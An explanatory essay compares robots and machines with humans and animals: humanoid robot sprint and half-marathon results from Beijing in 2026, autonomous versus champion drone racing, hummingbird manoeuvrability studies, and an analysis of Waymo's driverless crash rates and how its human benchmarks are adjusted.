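The second World Humanoid Robot Games ran from 22 to 26 August 2026 in Beijing's speed-skating hall. Tiangong Ultra, built by the Beijing company X-Humanoid, ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds on the first day. Robots of the same model lowered the time to 8.86 and then 8.64 seconds, ABC News reported in *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). All five finalists beat Usain Bolt's time of 9.58 seconds, whereas the previous year's winner took 21.50 seconds, according to 相 (2026) in *Autonomous athletes*.

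*Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 400 and 1,500 metres. The table also includes the average speeds.

| Event | Robot | Robot's time | Robot's speed (m/s) | Human record | Human speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Tiangong Ultra | 8.64 s | 11.6 | 9.58 s | 10.4 |
| 400 m | Tiangong Ultra | 38.15 s | 10.5 | 43.03 s | 9.3 |
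| 1,500 m | Lightning | 2:30.22 | 10.0 | 3:26 | 7.3 |
| Half-marathon | Lightning | 50:26 | 7.0 | 57:20 | 6.1 |

The robots' advantage was largest at 1,500 metres, where Lightning took 27% less time than the human record-holder, compared with 10% to 12% less in the other events. Humans run 1,500 metres much more slowly than 100 metres because their muscles tire. Motors do not tire in this way, but they can overheat over longer distances. The half-marathon also took place four months before the other races, and the robots improved in between.

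Several robot sprinters, including the 100-metre champion, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish. Some threw off sparks, and staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers before carrying almost all the robots away on stretchers. Zhuang's article about the 9.39-second run, *A Chinese Robot Beat Usain Bolt's 100-Meter Record*, says that many did not seem able to slow down on their own. The clock stops at the finish line, so a robot built only to win does not need to be able to stop safely. A human sprinter also does not need to slow down until the race is over, but normally walks away afterwards.

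Engineers can also change a robot's body between races. Honor lengthened Lightning's legs from 95 to 105 centimetres, according to Marathon Handbook's *Humanoid Robot Runs 9.39, Beating Usain Bolt's 100m World Record by 0.19*. The article likens this to the arguments about "super shoes" in human running, but notes that nobody accounts for changes in a robot's proportions in the same way. A robot model's record may therefore have been set by a somewhat different machine from the one that ran the previous race.

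### What the races overturned

Burden and colleagues reported that animals were faster than robots at every size, even on regular ground. The Beijing results overturn this for humans, at least on a track or a prepared road. Humans therefore no longer Pareto-dominate robots if speed on a prepared surface counts as a separate measure. If speed is only one part of a broader measure of agility, whether humans still Pareto-dominate robots depends on how much speed counts compared with turning and crossing rough ground.

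Robots have not caught up with the fastest animals. People are slow for their size. Zoologists have timed cheetahs, which usually weigh less than an adult human, at 25 to 30 metres per second. The humanoid robot Tiangong Ultra averaged 11.6 metres per second over its best 100 metres. Four-legged robots do not appear to be much faster. In January 2026 one set a record of just over 10 metres per second, according to China Daily's *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake* (2026). A robot would have to run 100 metres in about four seconds to match the slower cheetah figure.

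The events in the table did not test most of the other claims from 2024. The half-marathon followed city roads, and the organisers put rubble in a separate rescue competition, the "Baturu" Challenge, described in Beijing Municipal Government's *Marathon Ahead* (2026). Robots had to go round bends, but nobody scored how sharply they could turn. No event required a robot to run with a heavy load or a missing leg. The half-marathon did not measure range on one charge either, because the rules allowed battery swaps, which judges recorded. Kiplimo ran the distance mostly on energy his body had stored before the start.

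Tiangong Ultra showed one encouraging sign of robustness in the 400-metre final, when it tripped over a rival lying on the track, regained its balance and finished in 38.15 seconds. Recovering at that speed is impressive, but it was a single stumble on a flat track. More than half the teams in the April race had failed to finish.

The races also give some evidence about whether better parts or better ways of combining them matter more. Guo Yijie, the technical director for Tiangong Ultra, credited joints with more torque and speed, more reliable circuit boards and batteries that can discharge at high power. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University whose team set a robot record of 24.73 seconds for 100 metres in 2022, told Scientific American that the progress in the half-marathon came from "good old-fashioned engineering and investment." He saw no scientific advance in how the robots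 walked. These accounts suggest that, at least for speed, improving the parts was more useful than the 2024 review implied.

But some of the improvements concerned how parts affect one another. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, pointed out that the fastest robots in April had large hip and knee motors but light shins and feet. A runner loses energy each time a foot hits the ground, and lighter lower legs reduce the loss. Ding considered cooling the main obstacle over long distances, and Honor had adapted a liquid-cooling system from its phones. The tenfold advantage of motors over muscle in the 2024 comparison was in peak power, which an overheating motor cannot sustain for a half-marathon.

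X-Humanoid's engineers designed their smaller robot, Tien Kung Omni, to swing its arms like a person, but this put a heavy load on the shoulder joints and could make them overheat. After repeated training in simulation, the robot ran with its hands near its face, which the engineers had not planned, according to Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026). This solved the heating problem and let the legs keep their power while the arms did little work. The robot won the 400 metres for small robots in 45.66 seconds, slower than the human record. Comparing shoulder motors with shoulder muscles would not have shown that moving the arms differently would help a robot run.

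### Are the games an all-round benchmark?

Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) cites unnamed analysts who called the games an "all-round benchmark" of a robot's performance. Roboticists quoted elsewhere were less impressed. Fern told Zhuang that beating Bolt did not mean robots had surpassed humans at locomotion "in any general sense." He compared the races to Formula One, where people admire a faster lap without expecting it to transform transport. Michael Milford of Queensland University of Technology described the robots as capable in "very specific and somewhat contrived events."

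Popa (2026), in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, objects that the games measure "the one thing machines already do well" and leave out everything hard. This is a fair criticism of the sprints but not of the whole programme, whose 51 events included football, tennis, housework and emergency response. AsiaOne's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) also describes tests of packaging, warehouse work and connecting cables. The running records got much more attention. Fern was more impressed by a robot that played tennis against a person, because it had to track a fast ball and respond to an unpredictable opponent.

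Zhou Changjiu, a vice president of the RoboCup Federation, made a more modest case for robot sports. He told Sun and colleagues that different events test different abilities: sprints test speed, marathons test battery endurance and energy management, and football tests many abilities at once. This is a good reason to hold many events, but an all-round benchmark would also need the same robots to enter most of them and a rule for combining their scores, as in the decathlon. The four running records in the table belong to two models, and setting them did not require either model to do housework.

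The disagreement is partly about what people infer from a race. Brooks argues that they mistake performance for competence. A person who runs a fast half-marathon almost certainly has good balance and eyesight and can step around a dog, so people can reasonably infer these abilities from the runner's time. That inference fails for a robot whose engineers built it to run a course they had already mapped. Ding adds that because people find a fast half-marathon harder than folding laundry, they wrongly assume it is harder for a robot too.

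The running times still matter. Jonathan Hurst, who helped build Fern's record-setting robot and co-founded Agility Robotics, told Scientific American that criticising the robots for what they still can't do was like complaining that the first cars didn't fly. But he expects the real test to come in warehouses and factories, where robots will have to work on their own for hours and earn money. His company had spent much of the previous two years making its humanoid safe enough to work in a warehouse. Fern suggested putting a robot in a place it had never seen and having it get through a crowded market without hitting anyone, which no robot in the April race had to do.

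## Human pilots and autonomous drones in races

In drone racing, a person and a computer can fly the same model of quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, through the same gates. If the aircraft match, the result depends mostly on sensing and control. A race between a human sprinter and a robot sprinter is harder to interpret because their bodies differ, so a faster time can come from stronger motors, better control or both. Human drone pilots steer by remote control and wear goggles that show live video from the drone's front camera, which is why the sport is called first-person-view (FPV) racing.

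Autonomous drones were at first much slower than human pilots. In a 2019 contest, the professional pilot Gabriel Kocher flew the course in 6 seconds and the best autonomous drone took 11, according to the survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023). By June 2022, a neural network in Zurich was outracing three champion pilots in time trials. But unlike the pilots, who had only their video, the network had near-perfect data on the drone's position from a motion-capture system around the arena, as *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) states in its report of the trials.

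### Swift

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first system to race human champions on equal terms using only its onboard sensors and computer. Its vision software estimated the drone's position from a camera, motion sensors and a map of the gates. A neural network then set the total thrust and the rates of rotation, the same kinds of command a human pilot gives.

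The researchers trained the network by trial and error in a simulator, rewarding it for getting closer to the next gate, keeping that gate in view and steering smoothly, and penalizing it for crashing. Training took 100 million simulated steps, or 50 minutes on one workstation. Because no simulator matches a real drone exactly, the researchers also recorded about 50 seconds of flight on the real track. They used motion capture to measure the errors in Swift's position estimates and in the simulated physics, added those errors to the simulator and trained the network further. Swift had no outside help during the races.

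Swift raced the same three champions: Alex Vanover, Thomas Bitmatta and Marvin Schaepper. Their drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift's, and the pilots had a week to practise on the track, which had seven gates and a 75-metre lap. The first drone to complete three laps won. Swift won five of nine races against Vanover, four of seven against Bitmatta and six of nine against Schaepper.

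Swift won 15 of 25 races, which is weak evidence that it was the better racer, since a racer evenly matched with its opponent would win at least that many about a fifth of the time. The evidence that it was faster is stronger. Its best race was half a second quicker than any by a human, and only two of its ten losses were due to a lack of speed; in four it collided with the other drone, and in four it hit a gate. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) later calculated the best single laps from the recordings and found a small gap, with 5.11 seconds for Swift and 5.19 for the fastest human. The human pilots also reached a higher top speed, 21.5 metres per second against 19.4, but Swift made up for this by flying a shorter path with tighter turns.

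Swift and the human pilots flew matched aircraft, but they differed in what they could sense and how quickly they could react. Swift took 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, and expert pilots take about 220. At 20 metres per second, a drone travels 0.8 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.4 metres in 220. Swift also had motion sensors, whereas a pilot standing beside the track cannot feel the drone accelerate. The pilots' advantage was a camera that refreshed 120 times a second, four times as often as Swift's. It would be odd to remove all these differences, since they are part of what separates a person from a machine, but they mean that Swift's speed did not come only from better flying decisions. For example, Swift left the starting podium 120 milliseconds before the humans on average.

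Swift also depended on conditions the researchers had fixed in advance. The gates stayed in their mapped positions, the lighting was the same as in training, and there was only one opponent. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the vision system can fail if the track's appearance changes. They had not trained Swift to recover from a crash, while human pilots can hit something at full speed and keep flying if the drone still works. Swift could not detect its opponent and flew at the same pace whether it was ahead or behind, while a human pilot with a clear lead could slow down to avoid crashing.

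### Abu Dhabi, April 2025

Swift's developers could choose the arena and measure everything in it, but the AI teams in the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League could do neither. The league supplied their drones, each with one forward-facing camera and motion sensors, and banned motion capture even in practice. The indoor track had 11 gates, and each race lasted two laps.

A team from Delft University of Technology won the knockout tournament between humans and machines, beating three world-champion pilots. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports official times for the team's drone of 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 seconds in the semi-final. The fastest human finish from the semi-finals onwards was 19.14 seconds, so the drone was clearly quicker. But none of its three opponents recorded a finishing time against it, and the drone did not record one in the final.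 The three victories therefore provide limited evidence about close racing.

DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, contrasts this event with Swift's controlled laboratory. The contrast is fair, but the Abu Dhabi hall was also familiar to the Delft system. The system worked out its position by comparing camera images with a map of the gates, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that the drone had no preloaded map of the course. The team also made many flights in the hall. Its most reliable network completed about 38 of 43 flights, taking around 23 seconds for each.

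The engineers used these flights to improve the system, much as a pilot uses practice laps. They trained several networks, some faster and some safer, and chose the fastest to race against the humans. After a crash or repair, they flew a lap with a safer network and used the images to correct the software's value for the camera's angle. The network that won the solo time trial crashed twice in its first four flights because hard turns overloaded the motion sensors. The team then changed the software to use predicted accelerations whenever the sensors were overloaded, and the next three flights succeeded.

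The drone coped well with some faults. It completed the track with half of its camera images corrupted, though it crashed on a flight in which 75% were. The competition had four events, which *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) says tested different aspects of flight. Delft won the time trial, the straight-line drag race and the human tournament. Other drones caused it more trouble than the camera faults did. In the fourth event, with four autonomous drones on the track, its drone flew into a slower one while lapping it and finished third. Its software could not detect other aircraft. It also relied on the gates being rectangular, whereas people adapt to new gate shapes without training.

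### One champion in two arenas

Bosello and colleagues, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), tested the effect of changing the venue while keeping the same human opponent. Their autonomous drone raced Minchan Kim, a world-champion pilot from South Korea, first in the arena where they had developed it and then in a hangar without motion capture. Kim's drone carried lead-filled copies of the autonomous drone's computer and camera so that the two drones had the same weight and balance.

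| | Home arena: Kim | Home arena: AI | Hangar: Kim | Hangar: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lap (s) | 4.71 | 4.65 | 5.80 | 6.02 |
| Best lap (s) | 3.84 | 4.40 | 5.05 | 5.92 |
| Laps | 196 | 6 | 63 | 45 |
| Crashes | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The AI's average lap was faster than Kim's in the laboratory and slower in the hangar. Its laboratory lead is doubtful, so the averages are weak evidence that it lost an advantage by leaving the laboratory. The AI's laboratory average comes from six laps, and Kim's 196 laps include one of 15.75 seconds. Without that lap, Kim's average is 4.65 seconds, the same as the AI's. Kim also had the fastest single lap in both places.

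The AI's advantage was consistency. In the hangar, its lap times had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.40 for Kim's. Consistency would be valuable to a delivery company, but a pilot needs only one fast lap to win a time trial. Three of the AI's four crashes in the hangar were collisions with Kim, who recovered from two of them.

The researchers also prepared the machine for the hangar. They surveyed the gate positions and retrained the vision software on pictures of the venue, partly because sunlight through the windows kept changing the light. They later took the system to two more venues, one outdoors, with 80 new training images and newly calculated routes. There it beat another professional, Krutharth M. C., who races as Ion FPV. In the home arena, his average lap had been 38% slower than Kim's. A machine whose speed falls between theirs would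 beat one professional and lose to the other, so the result depends on which pilot it races.

### The 2026 races

The most recent match in Abu Dhabi between a human champion and a leading autonomous drone was a best-of-nine final in January 2026, when Kim faced TII's drone again. TII had just set the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, 12.032 seconds. The match reached 4–4, and Kim won the last heat when the drone hit a gate and could not recover, according to A2RL, the racing league. This does not overturn the Delft drone's 2025 result, because Kim was not among its opponents and TII's drone ran different software.

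Kim's tactics also mattered. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that he often let the autonomous drone take an early lead, flew cleanly behind it and waited for it to crash. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a TII researcher, said the difference was that Kim could recover after a fall. She added that unfamiliar lighting can affect an autonomous drone's camera, and that disturbances from a nearby drone can affect its sensors and make it lose control. Kim also had trouble with the other drone's turbulence, but kept flying. In a race between four autonomous drones earlier that day, two clipped gates almost at once, a third spiralled off course and only one finished cleanly.

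A2RL says that limiting autonomous drones to one camera and motion sensors allows a "like-for-like comparison" with human pilots. The comparison is closer than it was for drones with motion capture, but the autonomous drones still had data about their own motion, which no pilot can feel.

Unlike in the other races, teams in the AI Grand Prix, a contest for autonomous drones only, did not know exactly where the gates would be. Every team had the same model of drone. At the semi-final in California, a Kazakh team's drone took off at full speed and crashed into the frame of the first gate. A Czech team's drone found one gate, flew carefully through it and only then looked for the next, which one of its developers compared to a robot vacuum cleaner moving around a flat. The Czech team placed ninth out of fifteen and reached the final, Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*.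 Human pilots would presumably also slow down on an unfamiliar course, but none took part, so nobody could measure by how much.

### Manoeuvrability in hummingbirds

Even on a known track with no opponents, a lap time combines several abilities. Biologists have measured such abilities separately in hummingbirds. In a study published in *Science* in February 2018, Paolo Segre, Roslyn Dakin and colleagues filmed more than 200 wild-caught birds from 25 species in Central and South America. Tracking software picked out over 330,000 manoeuvres, according to the University of British Columbia's *Evolution—and skill—help hefty hummingbirds stay spry* (2018). The team sorted them into straight-line accelerations and braking, rotations of the body, and complex turns, which included smooth arcs and sharp changes of direction in which the bird pitches and rolls.

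Dakin, Segre and colleagues explain in *Hummingbird evolution reveals the biomechanical organization of maneuverability* that the scores fell into two groups. Accelerations and upward pitching formed one group, which depended on a species' muscle capacity. Downward pitching, turning left or right on the spot and the use of complex turns formed the other, which depended on wing loading, the weight that each unit of wing area supports. A species can therefore be strong in one group and weak in the other.

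Segre, Dakin and colleagues (2015) had earlier tracked 20 birds of a single species, Anna's hummingbird, in *Burst muscle performance predicts the speed, acceleration, and turning performance*. They found that muscle capacity predicted most of the scores. One number might have summarised manoeuvrability fairly well within that group, but it works less well across 25 species because evolution has changed muscles and wings separately.

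The larger study also found that big species outperformed small ones on many measures, although extra weight should make a bird slower to accelerate and turn. Larger species have evolved enough extra muscle and wing area to compensate. Dakin told The Wire that species from high altitudes, where the air is thin, matched lowland species on most measures but made fewer of the sharpest turns. Lowland birds therefore have a clear overall advantage only if sharp turns count for a lot.

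Birds also favoured the manoeuvres they were good at. Species with the power to accelerate through a turn tended to fly arcs rather than brake and turn on the spot. Because the researchers recorded what the birds chose to do, a bird that rarely made sharp turns may have been bad at them or may have had a better option. A racetrack avoids this problem by requiring every competitor to fly through the same gates, but it tests only the turns its designer included.

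### From lap times to manoeuvrability

A lap time is the sum of the times for each part of the track, so the track's designer determines how much each part counts. Swift was consistently faster off the podium and in tight turns such as the split-S, where a drone passes through a high gate and dives back through one beneath it. But it was not faster on every segment, so it did not Pareto-dominate the humans even on its own track. A designer might have reversed a lead of 0.08 seconds per lap by lengthening the parts where the humans were faster.

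The races do justify the narrower claim that an autonomous drone, using only what it carries on board, can fly a known series of gates faster than champion pilots. This would have been false in 2019. The Delft drone's margin was more than two seconds, so the choice of track is unlikely to explain the result. Extending the claim to manoeuvring in general would require evidence on recovering from collisions, avoiding other aircraft and flying through unfamiliar surroundings. In the races so far, people have been better at the first two, and the third has not been compared directly.

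In a better test, pilots and machines would fly matched drones on several tracks new to both, with the same number of practice flights on each. The organisers could vary the lighting, the gate shapes and the number of opponents one at a time, and report each result separately. They would also have to decide whether engineers may rewrite the software between flights, since the machines do much of their learning that way. Scores for acceleration, braking, rotation and turning, like those for the hummingbirds, would show which abilities produced a fast lap.

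Dakin thinks her team's method would work for any animal, and nothing in it seems to rule out drones. Finding a task for both would be harder, since a hummingbird won't fly a three-lap race. An escape test might suit both. A hovering Rivoli's hummingbird can react to a threat, turn its body and accelerate away in less than 0.2 seconds, according to *Hummingbirds use wing inertial effects to improve manoeuvrability*. Researchers could time a hovering drone as it dodged an approaching object, though Swift and the Delft drone would first need a way to detect the object.

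## Crash rates of human drivers and driverless cars

Crashes are so rare that a single car journey is almost no evidence of a driver's safety, whereas a single lap is good evidence of a drone pilot's speed. In 2022, police in the United States recorded roughly one crashed vehicle for every 300,000 miles of driving. Reliability on the road is still a task-specific measure, but measuring it takes an enormous amount of driving, and the result depends on where and when that driving took place.

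The fullest data on driverless cars come from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American cities by the end of June 2026. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

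### What a crash rate counts

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the *exposure*, usually the miles driven. The rate depends on whether researchers count crashes or crashed vehicles. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. For a driverless fleet, researchers count how many of its cars crash, so 3.3 is the matching human figure. Using 1.9 instead makes the fleet look more than 70% worse, relative to people, than it is.

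Crash severity also matters. American police grade a crash by its worst injury: none, possible, minor, serious or fatal. Waymo concentrates on crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deploys, and crashes with a serious injury or a death. It pays less attention to minor damage because people often don't report it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, estimates that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

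Companies have to report many driverless-car crashes that a human driver would not report to the police. Until 2025, federal rules counted it as a crash if a driverless car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 in which an automated system was driving, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Comparing all the companies' reports with police records would therefore make driverless cars look several times worse than they are.

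### Miles without a death

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and they are rare enough to be very hard to measure. Suppose a fleet's true rate is $F$ deaths per mile and every mile carries the same small risk. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is then about $e^{-Fn}$. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below $F$, a fleet has to go so far without a death that a fleet with a rate of $F$ would manage it only 5% of the time:

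$$e^{-Fn} = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{F} \approx \frac{3}{F}.$$

In *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that a driverless car was safe before its release. The death rate for human drivers was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death (2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

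A safe car can easily fail this test. A car with half the death rate of human drivers has a 22% chance of going 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the car needs about 435 million miles in total to pass by the same calculation.

The distance a driverless car must drive to show that it is as safe as human drivers also depends on the human death rate, and is shorter when that rate is higher. The American rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). The lower rate would require 272 million miles of driving, and the higher rate 214 million.

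The formula assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts RAND's conclusion but stresses this assumption. Waymo combines miles from all its software and hardware versions, so an old version's faults still count against the current one, and a new version's faults may not show up for a long time. The international safety standard ISO 21448 uses the same formula to decide when road testing can stop, but *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that the test driving also has to cover the relevant hazards. For example, driving 275 million miles round an empty car park would not show how a car handles a junction.

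### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo compares its cars with an estimate of how many crashes average local drivers would have had over the same miles. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with an injury, 82% fewer in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. They had about 3 crashes in the last category, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers. All these counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

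The next table breaks down the injury crashes by type. Its intervals come from applying the standard Poisson formula to Waymo's counts and treating the human estimate as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

| Type of injury crash | Human estimate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
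| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Rear-end crashes showed the least improvement and made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. This is expected when a car drives carefully among human drivers, since it can avoid hitting the vehicle in front but can do little to stop the driver behind from hitting it.

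In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison based on 56.7 million miles, nearly five times the earlier mileage. They found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%, according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*. The estimate is the same as the earlier one, and the interval is narrower.

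The data cannot yet show whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At RAND's rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the 95% standard, and a fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles to meet it. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes, so it groups them with serious injuries. Even 275 million miles without a death would not allow an exact comparison, because the national death rate includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. Waymo added about 51 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would reach 435 million in less than a year.

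The serious-injury result is much stronger. With 3 crashes against an expected 58, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%, if the benchmark is right. Serious injuries and deaths often have the same causes, such as speed and alcohol, so this is encouraging but indirect evidence about deaths. Driverless cars could have few serious crashes but a higher proportion of fatal ones.

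### How Waymo adjusts the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, which excludes freeways. It then makes two more adjustments.

The first adjustment is for location. Human crash rates are generally higher in dense parts of a city, where a taxi service does much of its driving. Waymo therefore weights each area's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, for an average of 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the right human benchmark for it is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A fleet with a crash rate of 2.8 would match the unadjusted human average but be 42% below the adjusted benchmark.

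The second adjustment is for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from police records. That figure comes from a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ between cities. But dropping the correction would lower the benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so if people fail to report some of those, its advantage is larger than its figures show.

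The adjustment for place has a bigger effect on the results, as the figures for each city suggest.

| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

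Waymo's crash rate varies little between cities, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. The percentage reductions therefore depend heavily on Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate in each city. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would fall from 82% to about 73%.

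The benchmark can also change between releases. For San Francisco it was 7.25 in Waymo's data to March 2026 and 6.71 three months later. A change in where the taxis drove is a more likely explanation than human drivers becoming 7% safer in three months, since new miles in quieter districts would lower the benchmark.

### Outside checks and criticisms

Waymo's researchers produced most of these comparisons, so the IIHS study is a useful independent check. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, in which Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a person to report. The rates were 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76% based on the count of 64 crashes. Its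 rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The two sources differ more on San Francisco. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, it was 4% higher. The IIHS figures include crashes that only damaged property and cover earlier years, so they would not necessarily match Waymo's 90% reduction in injury crashes. The difference is still a good reason not to rely too much on the city with the most favorable result.

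Critics also object that many of the taxis are empty. Fewer people can be hurt when an empty car crashes, which would lower the injury rate even if the machine drove no better. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes in federal reports involved a car without passengers. In the sample Jang compared with police-reported crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

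Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The reply is convincing because the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. As a rough estimate from Jang's figures, Waymo's injury reduction would be about 72% instead of 82% if all the empty taxis had carried passengers and injuries had risen in proportion.

Another dispute is about which human drivers to compare with driverless cars. The average includes people who are drunk, sleepy or texting, and many who drive old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car is a harder standard. Waymo defends the average because it wants to know how its service changes the safety of existing traffic, and because nobody knows how many miles sober drivers drive. The average is a reasonable standard for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, but it does not help a careful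 driver decide whether to take one.

In a comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than the overall driving population. Compared with only vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, they had 86% and 90% fewer, so newer cars explain very little of the difference. Waymo's cars were not compared separately with sober or attentive drivers.

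Waymo cannot adjust its human benchmark for the time of day because human mileage data are annual averages. People crash more often late at night, so the benchmark is too low if the taxis do a larger share of their driving at that time than people do, and too high if they do a smaller share. The cars can also request information from a human agent in unusual situations, so the crash rates measure the cars and their support staff together.

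### Dusk and turning

An average can also hide situations in which the machine is worse. The best-known evidence of this is now somewhat old. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) collected data on 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation and about 35,000 crashes of ordinary vehicles. The first group mixed 1,099 crashes of highly automated vehicles with 1,001 crashes of cars whose driver-assistance systems need constant supervision.

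The main analysis compared 548 crashes of highly automated vehicles in California with crashes of human-driven vehicles, matching each automated vehicle's crash with five human drivers' crashes at the same or a similar location, on the same day of the week and at a similar time. A statistical model estimated which features distinguished the two groups. An odds ratio below 1 means that a feature was less common among the automated vehicles' crashes, after allowing for the other features.

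| Feature of the crash | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the road | 0.02 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Broadside collision | 0.17 | 0.09–0.33 |
| Going straight ahead | 0.30 | 0.18–0.50 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20–0.58 |
| Rear-end collision | 0.46 | 0.32–0.66 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42–2.78 |
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55–10.79 |

News coverage turned this into a simple ranking, as in Hope's (2024) headline, *Self-Driving Cars Safer Than Humans Except in Turns, Study Finds*. Abdel-Aty and Ding encouraged that reading by writing that automated vehicles' accidents occur 5.25 times as often as human ones at dawn or dusk. Their method cannot show this because every case and every control is a crash. It compares the mix of crashes without measuring how many miles either group drove safely at those times.

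Odds ratios and crash rates can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that, over the same distance, people have 20 turning crashes and 80 others, while driverless cars have 10 turning crashes and 10 others. The odds that a crash involved turning are 1 to 4 for people and 1 to 1 for driverless cars, so the odds ratio is 4. Yet the driverless cars had half as many turning crashes. Turning makes up a larger share of their crashes only because they had one-eighth as many crashes of other kinds.

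The dusk result is also based on few crashes. In the supplement by Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2.55% of the 548 automated-vehicle crashes, or about 14, happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.89% of human crashes in the full dataset. The share was therefore lower for automated vehicles before matching and adjustment, and the fivefold figure depends on the model. Matching by time of day probably makes that figure fragile, because two crashes at the same hour usually happen in similar light, and only the few groups in which the light differed can contribute to the estimate. Turning was involved in about 59 of the automated vehicles' crashes, or 10.8%, almost the same as the 10.5% among human drivers.

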